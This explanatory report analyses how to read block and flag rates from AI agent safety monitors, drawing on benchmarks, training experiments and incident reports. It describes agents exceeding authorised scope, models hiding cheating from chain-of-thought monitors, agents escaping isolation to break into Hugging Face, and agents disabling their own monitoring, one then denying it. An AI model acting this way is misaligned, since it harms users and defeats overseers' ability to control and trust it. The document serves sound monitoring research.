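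The staged setting could have biased the human result in either direction. The testers had no stake in the code and might have been more careful with their own projects. But they knew they were being evaluated, and a command that didn't arise from the task might have stood out. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier to judge than the cases of disputed consent that caused most of the misses in March. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If it reused a few, the 1,053 trials provide less evidence about the classifier than 1,053 different commands would.

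Anthropic ran the trial to support making its own product the default, and the results include no false positive rate for auto mode. A monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, auto mode caught so many more of these commands than the testers did that the difference is hard to explain away. The 89% figure is less likely to carry over to other settings.

### Ambiguous instructions

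An independent test produced a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for routine administrative work. The requests were to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files ("artifacts"). They varied in how specific they were, how many targets they seemed to cover and whether a mistake would affect a production system. For each request, a fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised, based on details such as the ticket number and the owner.

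The researchers ran the requests through Claude Code in auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them (56%) affected targets outside the authorised set.

| Task | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 | 17 | 6 | 51 | 47% | 11% |
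| Delete artifacts | 6 | 78 | 1 | 3 | 7% | 25% |
| Delete branches | 5 | 17 | 2 | 8 | 23% | 20% |
| Restart services | 1 | 3 | 13 | 27 | 25% | 33% |
| **All** | **27** | **115** | **22** | **89** | **19%** | **20%** |

Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked harmless actions about as often as dangerous ones. Overall, 55% of the blocked actions were dangerous, compared with 56% of all actions, so a block carried almost no information about danger. With recall and the false positive rate this close, the Rogan-Gladen estimator is useless. Results varied by type of action, however, and auto mode was more than four times as likely to block a dangerous job cancellation as a harmless one.

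Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier never received. Of the 253 actions, 93 were file edits inside the project directory, which skip the classifier. These edits included 51 of the 115 misses. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often edited a file that recorded the system's state. Ji and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to avoid the classifier.

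Missing coverage explains less than half of the gap. The classifier missed 64 (70%) of the 91 dangerous actions that reached it. If it had missed only 17% of them, the overall miss rate would have been about 47%, even with all 51 unreviewed edits counted as misses.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of cases. The 52 actions in Anthropic's set came from ordinary work in which Claude had overstepped. AmPermBench deliberately places authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so two jobs may differ only in their owner or ticket number. The classifier doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, so it often can't identify a job's owner. Anthropic acknowledges and accepts this limitation.

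Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to how sweeping a command looks rather than checking whether the user authorised each target. It missed 94% of dangerous actions when the request named a single target and 78% when the request was broadest, though they caution that differences between the tasks explain part of the gap. Auto mode also blocked more when production systems were involved, with its block rate rising from 11% on low-risk requests to 29% on high-risk ones, but the share of correct blocks stayed at about 55%.

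The extra blocks usually did not improve the result. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely with permission checks turned off and 42 in auto mode. The researchers ran each request only once in each setting.

The labels seem fairly reliable under the benchmark's rule. A second model, Claude Opus, applied the rule to each action, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

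It is harder to tell whether the unreviewed edits were dangerous. Anthropic exempts them because users can inspect and undo the changes. That reasoning works for ordinary source code, but less well for a file that controls live infrastructure, which could change before anyone reviews the edit. In AmPermBench, the files stand in for live systems. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used such different work. They tested the classifier as it was in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given it more information about the state of the code it protects.

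### Attacks and synthetic cases

Some of that extra information came from a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic about some of those that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks it had not disclosed. The miss rate across disclosed and undisclosed attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

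On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 12% of this group as well, the new version would miss nearly 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic saw. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. It also doesn't say whether the change caused more false alarms. Anthropic warns against using the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

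The 720 failed attacks in the Trajectory Labs test are an even worse measure of recall, because the attacks hardly ever worked with permission checks off either. Trajectory Labs had also developed them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't one of the three Claude models tested. That kept the comparison between models fair, but a determined attacker would adapt to the model in use.

The same test provides more information about OpenAI's Codex, because its underlying model failed more often. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, or about 137 and 42 of the 720 attempts. The protected setup therefore prevented roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The sandbox, which full access turns off, may account for some of that reduction. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published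 the result.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, welcomed the result of zero but wanted more independent confirmation. Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode* describes a laboratory demonstration from late August in which an attack on auto mode worked, but notes that the demonstration's five runs cannot establish how often such attacks would succeed.

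OpenAI tested Auto-review on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied the action in 90.3% of cases where an overeager agent was about to transfer data by mistake, weaken security or do something irreversible. Anthropic measured auto mode's 83% on real cases, which may differ a lot in difficulty from OpenAI's synthetic ones, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

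Auto-review also denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, exposure of secrets or uploads to outside services. That share falls to 90.2% when the count includes destructive deletions and data tampering. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. If the researchers were right, some of those misses were labelling errors.

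Auto-review also scored 96.1% on the hard version of a benchmark called MonitoringBench, but this result counts runs rather than individual actions. A run counts as caught if Auto-review would reject any action in it. A monitor that caught only half of all dangerous actions would still catch 97% of runs containing five of them, assuming its errors were independent. The 96.1% therefore can't be used as a measure of recall per action.

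Tests with live agents are also complicated because the monitor can judge only the actions the agent attempts. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for AI agents, tested auto mode by instructing Claude to make particular tool calls. Claude did not always make them, and the calls it didn't make were left out of auto mode's score, so auto mode was tested on fewer calls than the other defences. If Claude tends to refuse the worst calls, the score reflects the monitor's performance on the less obviously harmful ones. That is reasonable for estimating what would happen in use, since the agent's refusals also prevent harm, but it makes the monitor hard to compare with others.

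### The policy behind the labels

All of these rates depend on someone's decision about what counts as dangerous, and a different decision can change the rate. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and recorded whether each model made any change that the user had not authorised. This happened in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. Counting only changes that were visible outside the user's workspace, such as an email to a customer, lowers the figure for the same runs to 7.6%.

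The violation rate depends just as much on how the benchmark treats ambiguous requests. In 45 of the tasks, the user's request could refer to more than one thing, such as two emails with the same subject. The benchmark counts any change as a violation unless the model asks for clarification first, and 38.8% of runs on these tasks broke that rule. These runs account for more than half of all violations. If a company allowed its agents to pick the most likely match without asking, the overall rate would be about 6.5%.

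At Uber, Pal and colleagues found that relabelling changed a monitor's false positive rate. The figures here are rates of dangerous behaviour by agents, so the choice of policy also changes the base rate.

Some tests reduce disagreement by leaving out the cases people are most likely to argue about. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a monitor that gives each action a severity from 1 to 10 and blocks those above a threshold the user can set. On Apollo's synthetic test set, the default version caught 92.9% of actions at severity 8 to 10 and blocked none at severity 1 to 3. Neither rate includes actions at severity 4 to 7, such as reading password files without a reason or overwriting a branch that colleagues use. A company that wants to stop such actions needs a recall figure that includes them. Apollo chose the threshold and the models using this test set, so results on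 new cases may be worse.

Reviewers agree much more easily when the rules are clear and the information is complete. Jing and colleagues wrote 200 authorisation cases, each including the policy and the evidence of permission, and three security experts independently gave the same answer on 186 of them. Real sessions rarely include such a complete record of what the user permitted.

### Using the rates in the block-rate equation

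An operator using a published error rate should first check that it applies to the same version of the monitor, with the same rules and unit of counting. Combining auto mode's 0.4% from March with its 89% from August fails this check, because Anthropic strengthened the classifier between the two publications and hasn't published a new false positive rate. The changes that raised recall may also have increased false alarms.

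Even if the monitor is unchanged, it is risky to use a false positive rate measured elsewhere, because the rate depends heavily on the work. The classifier blocked 32% of the harmless actions it reviewed in AmPermBench. If one in 100 harmless actions at a company resembled those, and the rest had a false positive rate of 0.4%, the overall rate would be about 0.7%. That is higher than the 0.5% block rate in the earlier example, so anyone who assumed 0.4% would mistake false alarms for evidence of danger.

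Instead of borrowing this rate, the operator can estimate precision by reading a sample of the monitor's blocks. Only recall, R, then has to come from a test. If the monitor blocks 0.5% of actions and a fifth of those blocks are correct, it catches 1,000 dangerous actions per million actions and misses 1,000 × (1 − R)/R.

For routine coding, the 52 overeager actions are the best available basis for estimating R, because they are the only real ones in auto mode's published tests. Their interval puts recall between about 70% and 91%, which gives roughly 100 to 430 missed actions per million. This range accounts only for the small sample, not for dangerous actions that nobody noticed or for differences between Anthropic's employees and other users.

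The other recall figures fit narrower circumstances. The 94% recall on synthetic attempts at data theft applies to similar attempts to move data, and would imply about 60 misses per million if all the danger were of that kind. AmPermBench's 30%, for dangerous actions that reached the classifier, is more relevant to an agent that manages shared systems from vague instructions, and would imply about 2,400 misses per million. An operator whose agents do both kinds of work needs an average weighted by how often each kind of danger occurs, which the operator can't calculate from the block log.

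Some dangerous actions may never reach the monitor. If a share c reaches it and the monitor catches a share R of those, recall over all dangerous actions is c × R. In AmPermBench, 64% of the dangerous actions reached the classifier and it caught 30% of those, which gives the overall recall of 19%. If the block rate counts only reviewed actions, the equation should use the recall on those actions (30% here), and the operator has to estimate the danger among unreviewed actions separately.

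## How agents change when they are blocked or penalised

Tests measure a monitor's error rates on a fixed set of actions, but a working agent can react to the monitor. It can change its behaviour within a task after a denial, and training can change the underlying model if the monitor's verdicts affect the reward. A fall in the block rate may therefore mean that the agent is attempting fewer dangerous actions, that its dangerous actions have become harder to recognise, or that it is giving up sooner after each denial, which leaves fewer repeats to count.

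### Retries and intentions

In Anthropic's Claude Code, auto mode lets a blocked agent look for a safer path until it reaches three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is available to take over then, Claude Code ends the process. OpenAI says Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. Such limits cap the number of blocks that one persistent agent can add to a log.

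Two agents with the same dangerous intentions can have different shares of blocked actions. For example, say each agent works through ten tasks and in each one intends to do one dangerous thing, such as deleting a colleague's branch. Each of these counts as one intention, however many commands the agent tries. Each agent also takes 1,000 harmless actions in total, and the monitor makes no mistakes. The first agent drops its plan after one denial, so 10 of its 1,010 actions are blocked, or 1.0%. The second tries two more commands in each task, until the third denial returns control to the user, so 30 of its 1,030 actions are blocked, or 2.9%. Both agents had ten dangerous intentions and carried out none of them.

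Persistence does more harm when the monitor makes mistakes. The next table assumes that the monitor has an 83% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others.

| | Gives up after one denial | Tries up to three times |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous intentions | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts | 100 | 252 |
| Blocked attempts | 83 | 209 |
| Intentions carried out | 17 | 43 |

Recall per attempt is 83% in both columns, but the monitor stops only 57% of the persistent agent's intentions. The independence assumption is too pessimistic for an agent that repeats the same command, since the classifier will usually classify it the same way each time. The assumption is more reasonable for an agent that tries a different method on each attempt.

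Operators should count distinct intentions as well as blocked attempts, and check how many of those intentions the agent later carried out. A workable rule is to count attempts within one task as a single intention if they have the same target and the same effect. This still requires some judgement, because a safer alternative and a disguised repeat can look alike.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) show how much repeated calls can matter. Their system checks an agent's tool calls against formal rules, and they tested it with five language models on simulated customer-service tasks. In one condition, the system told the agent only that a denied call had not run. In the other, it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The added feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719.

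In a smaller set of denials, 271 blocked calls came from 141 distinct actions without feedback, and 144 came from 104 with feedback. Blocked calls fell by 47% and distinct actions by 26%, so about half of the drop in calls came from agents repeating each blocked action less often. The agents ran each task once per condition with a simulated customer, so chance may explain part of the difference.

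Sankar and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether any action that ran had broken the benchmark's full policy, which includes requirements their formal rules leave out. The model flagged 5.6% of episodes with bare denials and 6.5% of those with feedback. The gap is small and the model can be wrong, but by this measure violations didn't fall when blocked calls did.

Counting by task can mislead because a run with a denied transfer may also include a successful payment. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make payments, reports 187 denied transfers in 172 test runs at its middle levels, and 15 of those runs also included a successful payment. At the level where the policy refused every transfer, the agents made 9,385 denied calls in 4,960 runs, or nearly two per run.

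An operator also cannot simply discard repeated attempts. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, describes an airline customer who confirmed a booking. The first attempt failed because of a data-format error, and the agent silently tried again. The check blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the customer's confirmation. The paper treats a retry as a separate event to authorise because the agent may have changed the request since the user approved it, even though blocking a harmless retry like this one looks like a false alarm.

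### The 2025 training experiment

A denial affects what an agent does next in a task, while training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a flag from the monitor lowers the score, the model can avoid the penalty by not misbehaving or by misbehaving without the signs that the monitor recognises.

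OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it acts. In each task, the model received a partly written program and had to make all the tests pass. It could cheat, for instance by making the program skip its tests. A second model, GPT-4o, read the chain of thought and flagged signs of cheating.

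The researchers compared a baseline training run, in which the monitor's flags had no effect on the reward, with one in which the model received a lower reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The penalised model cheated less often than the baseline model and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. The baseline model had stated its plan to cheat in its reasoning, but the penalised model discussed the code as if it were looking for an ordinary fix.

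The flag rate can be badly misleading in this situation. Suppose training reduces cheating from 60% of attempts to 40%, but the monitor's recall falls from 90% to 5%. Ignoring false alarms, the flag rate drops from 54% to 2%. Anyone who assumed recall was still 90% would conclude that the model now cheats on about 2% of attempts, when the true rate is 40%.

The monitor in this comparison read only the chain of thought, because OpenAI wanted to study the effect of penalising reasoning in isolation. A monitor that also read the model's edits could have seen the model disabling tests. The experiment therefore shows that training against a monitor can destroy that monitor's recall, though other checks may still work. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models.

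### Later evidence on monitoring reasoning

Researchers have since tried to measure how well a monitor can read a given model, a property they call monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines one common score as the monitor's recall multiplied by one minus its false positive rate, or R(1 − F). A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its false positive rate is 100%. Unlike the block rate, the score doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves.

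Results from late 2025 were fairly reassuring. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) found that several leading models wrote reasoning that was easy to follow and fairly complete, though it did not test models that were trying to evade a monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which used 24 test environments, found that reading the reasoning worked substantially better than reading actions and outputs alone in almost every setting. Monitorability also held up over two large reinforcement-learning runs, although OpenAI cautioned that much larger runs might reduce it.

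OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested 13 models on instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, and slightly more often when told that someone was monitoring them. A model that can't follow such an instruction may also be unable to hide its reasoning deliberately.

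Test results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, weakened that reassurance. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports from the model's system card that Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases for reasoning of moderate length. Two earlier models did so far less often, GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to perform sabotage tasks.

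Astra's design may also hide some of its reasoning. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model passes information repeatedly through part of its network without writing text in between. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited this technique to keep the reasoning legible.

Later work suggests that the decline goes beyond one model. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible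 were weakening in its own tests.

A monitor can miss more violations when it also sees the agent's reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't include the number of records or an explanation, so the result is weak evidence about monitors in general. A plausible justification in the reasoning could persuade a reviewer, and Anthropic removed the agent's prose from auto mode's input to avoid this danger.

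### Observing, denying and training

What a trend in the block or flag rate can mean depends on where the monitor's verdicts go.

| Use of the verdict | What a fall can mean besides better behaviour | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor only observes | Different work, or a new model that the monitor reads less well | The same tasks and a frozen monitor, with recall measured again for each model |
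| The agent sees its denials | Fewer retries, or detours that the monitor does not recognise | Distinct intentions, and a check of what the agent changed |
| The verdict affects training | The model has learned to avoid this monitor's flags | A held-out monitor, or an independent measure of the outcome |

When the agent sees its denials, the actions before the first denial in each task are especially useful, because the agent hasn't reacted to one. If the share of dangerous actions among them stays the same while the overall block rate falls, the agent is probably retrying less. To find out whether it has switched to detours, someone has to check the result of the task, as Ji and colleagues did when they looked at which targets an agent had changed. An agent could also lower the number of blocked actions by weakening the monitoring, as some deployed agents have done.

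A held-out monitor is one whose verdicts never affect the reward. If its flags fall along with the training monitor's, the model's behaviour has more likely improved. If only the training monitor's flags fall, the model has probably learned to evade that monitor. The held-out monitor should use different evidence, such as the model's actions instead of its reasoning, because two similar monitors may miss the same things. Measuring outcomes directly, where possible, avoids this problem. In a coding task, for example, a developer can run a separate set of tests that the model can't see or edit.

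Developers can't always be sure that a monitor only observes. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case in which OpenAI discovered that some of its training graders could read the models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts at training tasks. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

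OpenAI found no clear damage to monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in its review, but pointed out that the tests could have missed a narrow effect. If a model had occasionally mentioned a dangerous goal and training had taught it to stop mentioning it, its average monitorability score might not have changed.

A model can also learn about a monitor without any penalty on its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) repeated an experiment in which researchers trained a customer-support model on synthetic documents. The documents first taught it to conceal product defects, then described a monitor that would read its reasoning and a threat of shutdown if the monitor detected concealment. None of the documents contained examples of disguised reasoning, but the model's reasoning still became harder to read. When a product had a defect, the model denied it in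 55.6% of conversations, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. The monitor therefore caught about 220 denials and missed about 336 per 1,000 such conversations.

Further training made the model more honest, which lowers the flag rate, and improved the monitor's recall, which raises it. If denials had fallen by half, to 27.8%, while recall doubled to 79%, the monitor would still have flagged about 22% of conversations. An operator watching only the flag rate would have seen no change, even though missed deceptions would have fallen from 336 to 58 per 1,000 conversations.

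In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took this as a sign of better alignment, and Astra was also less likely to violate safety and security restrictions in OpenAI's other evaluations. But the same overview reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If that halved the monitor's recall, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved as often as Sol.

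One outcome measure, however, was worse for Astra. Financial Express reports that in AISI tests, Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its authorised scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when the instructions explicitly prohibited anything not listed. These were cybersecurity tasks, so Astra could still behave better than its predecessor in ordinary coding. To interpret the halved flags, OpenAI would need to identify each model's dangerous actions from their effects, without relying on the monitor, and then measure what share of those actions the monitor had flagged.

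## Reports from deployed AI agents

Counts from real use avoid the artificial setting of a test, but nobody has labelled the actions beforehand.

### OpenAI's internal alerts

In March 2026, OpenAI released counts of about 1,000 conversations with moderate alerts in tens of millions of agent runs, which give only a rough rate. If "tens of millions" means 10 to 100 million, the rate was between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. That range is itself approximate because it divides conversations by runs, and one conversation may include several runs. Staff attacks on the system caused many of the alerts, so the rate for ordinary work was lower by an unknown amount.

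A thousand alerts in five months is six or seven a day, few enough for people to read every one and work out the monitor's precision.

The monitor raised no real alerts at its highest level, so the rule-of-three limit of about one in three million runs also applies to the rate of false alarms at that level.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the severity scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The monitor assigns level 4 when the behaviour seems to belong to a broader misaligned plan. By September 2026, it had assigned level 4 only by mistake or in synthetic tests of the monitor.

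Those tests suggest that the monitor can detect scripted scheming. How often it would detect real scheming is unknown, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI's October description of its monitoring system gave no detection rates. Agents could also do a lot of damage without any incidents at level 4, the top level, because that level depends on the agent's apparent motives as well as on the harm. An agent that deletes a customer's data just to finish its task belongs at level 3.

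### Activity outside the monitors' coverage

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's misalignment monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but did not run on these evaluations. The runs behind the attack therefore triggered no alerts from those monitors. OpenAI discovered the activity about a week after the break-in, when a separate security alert pointed to unusual use of credentials.

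OpenAI later tested its monitors on the incident and said they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that coverage was a weak point, but weaker evidence of recall, because OpenAI had used its investigation to improve recall on the same kinds of behaviour. A real case from September is more persuasive. Diario TI reports that the monitors took 15 minutes to detect a model that had reached the internet from a training environment meant to be isolated.

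After the July incident, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Any rise in alerts since then could come from the wider monitoring.

Coverage can also be lower than the operator believes. In March, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Over the summer, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, tested the version of the monitoring system in use until 21 July. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

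If the unreviewed tenth resembled the rest, the correction would be small. A monitor that raised 1,000 alerts would have raised about 1,110 with full coverage. But if the unreviewed tenth contained half of all dangerous actions, even a monitor that made no mistakes would catch only the other half.

Agents can make unmonitored activity riskier than monitored activity by weakening the monitoring themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents did this during internal coding tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates them to 3 and 6 October and notes that neither led to a breach of an outside service. In the first case, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, an agent silenced the alerts that a monitor sent to people, though the monitor kept recording its findings.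 In the second, an agent removed a monitor from software it was migrating and then told the user that it had not. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent that was itself still monitored launched a workload with monitoring turned off.

These cases affect the figures differently. Silencing alerts means people receive fewer of them, but anyone who checks the monitor's records can still find the problems. Removing a monitor removes its workload from both the flag count and the total, so the flag rate for the remaining workloads can look normal. Help Net Security quotes OpenAI as saying it has no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. The agents may have misread their instructions, but the effect on the figures is the same whatever the reason.

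OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, so a deployment with no alerts at that level may still have included an agent that removed a monitor and denied doing so. Help Net Security also reports that OpenAI has updated Auto-review to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. This change should raise Auto-review's denial rate even if agents make such attempts no more often than before.

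### Anthropic's flagged sessions

Anthropic used production data to compare auto mode with manual approval when it made auto mode the default in August 2026. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a production database and 10 for company-wide, irreversible harm. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

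Among flagged sessions, harm at severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic took this as a sign that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. That conclusion is about all sessions, so it also depends on how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't give.

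The table below shows how much this matters, assuming there were 100,000 sessions in each mode and the pipeline flagged 1% of the manual ones. It excludes any harm in unflagged sessions.

| | Flagged sessions | Share with serious unrequested harm | Harmful sessions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 1,000 | 6.3% | 63 |
| Auto mode, flagged half as often | 500 | 2.4% | 12 |
| Auto mode, flagged equally often | 1,000 | 2.4% | 24 |
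| Auto mode, flagged 2.6 times as often | 2,625 | 2.4% | 63 |
| Auto mode, flagged four times as often | 4,000 | 2.4% | 96 |

The flagging rates could easily differ because auto mode lets Claude work longer without stopping, so a session may contain more actions that could be flagged. If most of the extra flags are false alarms, they reduce the share of flagged sessions with real harm without making auto mode safer. The same would happen if the pipeline flags sessions for attempts that the classifier stopped. But longer sessions give an agent more opportunities to do harm, so counting harm per action might make auto mode look even better.

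Users also chose their own mode, and may have based that choice on the task. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Anyone who did so in May and June put their riskiest work in the manual group. This could explain part of the gap, since severity 7 is the level for damage to production systems.

The grading may also favour auto mode. The classifier's typical mistake is to assume consent, so many of the harmful actions it lets through probably look authorised to a language model. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would treat these actions as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. It would probably miss a smaller share in manual sessions, where no classifier has already filtered out the more obvious cases.

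Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions either. With about 210 flagged sessions in each group, a difference of this size would barely be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With several thousand, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the other problems would remain. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested. If each level includes all the more severe ones, as the label "7+" suggests, many sessions are counted at more than one level.

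Publishing the share of sessions flagged in each mode would largely resolve the first problem. To remove the effect of users' choices, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random.

The same announcement describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of software running on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In a third, a user asked for read-only access to billing and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

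These examples show that auto mode makes some correct blocks and that a single one can be very valuable. Saving those training jobs may well have been worth thousands of unnecessary retries, but a block rate counts a block that saves a job the same as one that forces a needless retry. The examples can't show what share of the actions auto mode should block it actually blocks. Anthropic presumably chose them because they were striking, and three catches are compatible with a recall of 95% or 20%.

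### From detections to unsafe events

Companies that sell monitoring have a reason to make detection counts sound alarming. Techzine reports that AgentMon, a product from the software company Codenotary, monitors more than three million AI-agent interactions a day, and that about 7% trigger a security, compliance or operational detection. The article describes these as "around 210,000 potentially unsafe or non-compliant AI events daily".

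The multiplication is correct, but the risks AgentMon is meant to detect include excessive token consumption (an agent processing more text than it should), abnormal retries and tasks that keep repeating. These waste money and may deserve attention, but most people wouldn't call them unsafe. The article also doesn't report how many detections anyone checked. Suppose one interaction in 1,000 is dangerous and AgentMon catches every one. Then 3,000 of the day's detections would be dangerous interactions, and nearly 99% would be something else. All 210,000 could be dangerous only if at least 7% of everything these agents do were dangerous.

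The daily total also grows with the number of customers. Techzine suggests that the total may already have reached 250,000. At the same 7% rate, about 3.6 million interactions a day would produce that total without any change in how the agents behave.

In a simulation of internal coding work, OpenAI's monitor raised a flag of severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks and a severity 3 flag on 0.063%. Depending on which flags one counts, one could report that Astra misbehaved in about one task in seven or one in 1,600. OpenAI says that most misaligned behaviour is low in severity, such as overstating confidence or claiming success too readily.

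OpenAI is more careful in its documentation for customers who receive misalignment alerts, telling them to treat an alert's category as a concern to investigate. It also warns that a recorded safety block does not confirm that execution stopped or that the agent's earlier actions were reversed. A customer who counts these blocks as prevented actions could therefore get the count wrong, even if the alerts were accurate.

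### The limits of production data

In a late-2026 post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI acknowledges that production counts depend on the work its models receive and the failures its monitors can detect. Models are hard to compare because users, tasks and settings change, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. OpenAI's internal data also reflects how its researchers work, so the results may not apply to its customers.

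OpenAI adds that blocking limits what it can learn about how a model would have acted without the safeguard. Its timeline of the July incident, for example, begins on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. If a monitor had blocked that note, the log would have recorded one trivial violation. Blocking it might have been much better for everyone, but OpenAI would have had little reason to suspect that its agents could break into another company.

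A monitor that blocks actions may record only the first step of an episode that could otherwise have become severe. If a company switched from only observing to blocking, it would probably log fewer severe cases even if its agents were just as inclined to cause them. Some of that decline would reflect harm the blocks prevented, but it would not show that the agents had improved.

### Comparisons on the same work

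One solution is to give different models the same work. OpenAI did this in the simulation where GPT-6 Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from internal use of Codex, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had each model write a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses, and the same monitor graded both sets of results.

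| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 flags | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with severity 1 or 2 flags | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The 53% reduction in severity 3 flags is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval is roughly 30% to 69%, assuming the flags are independent. A different mix of tasks can't explain it either, because both models started from the same conversations.

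The equation for the block rate shows why this design helps, and it works equally well for flags. Suppose the monitor has the same recall R and false positive rate F for both models. Subtracting Astra's equation from Sol's gives

B(Sol) − B(Astra) = [p(Sol) − p(Astra)] × (R − F)

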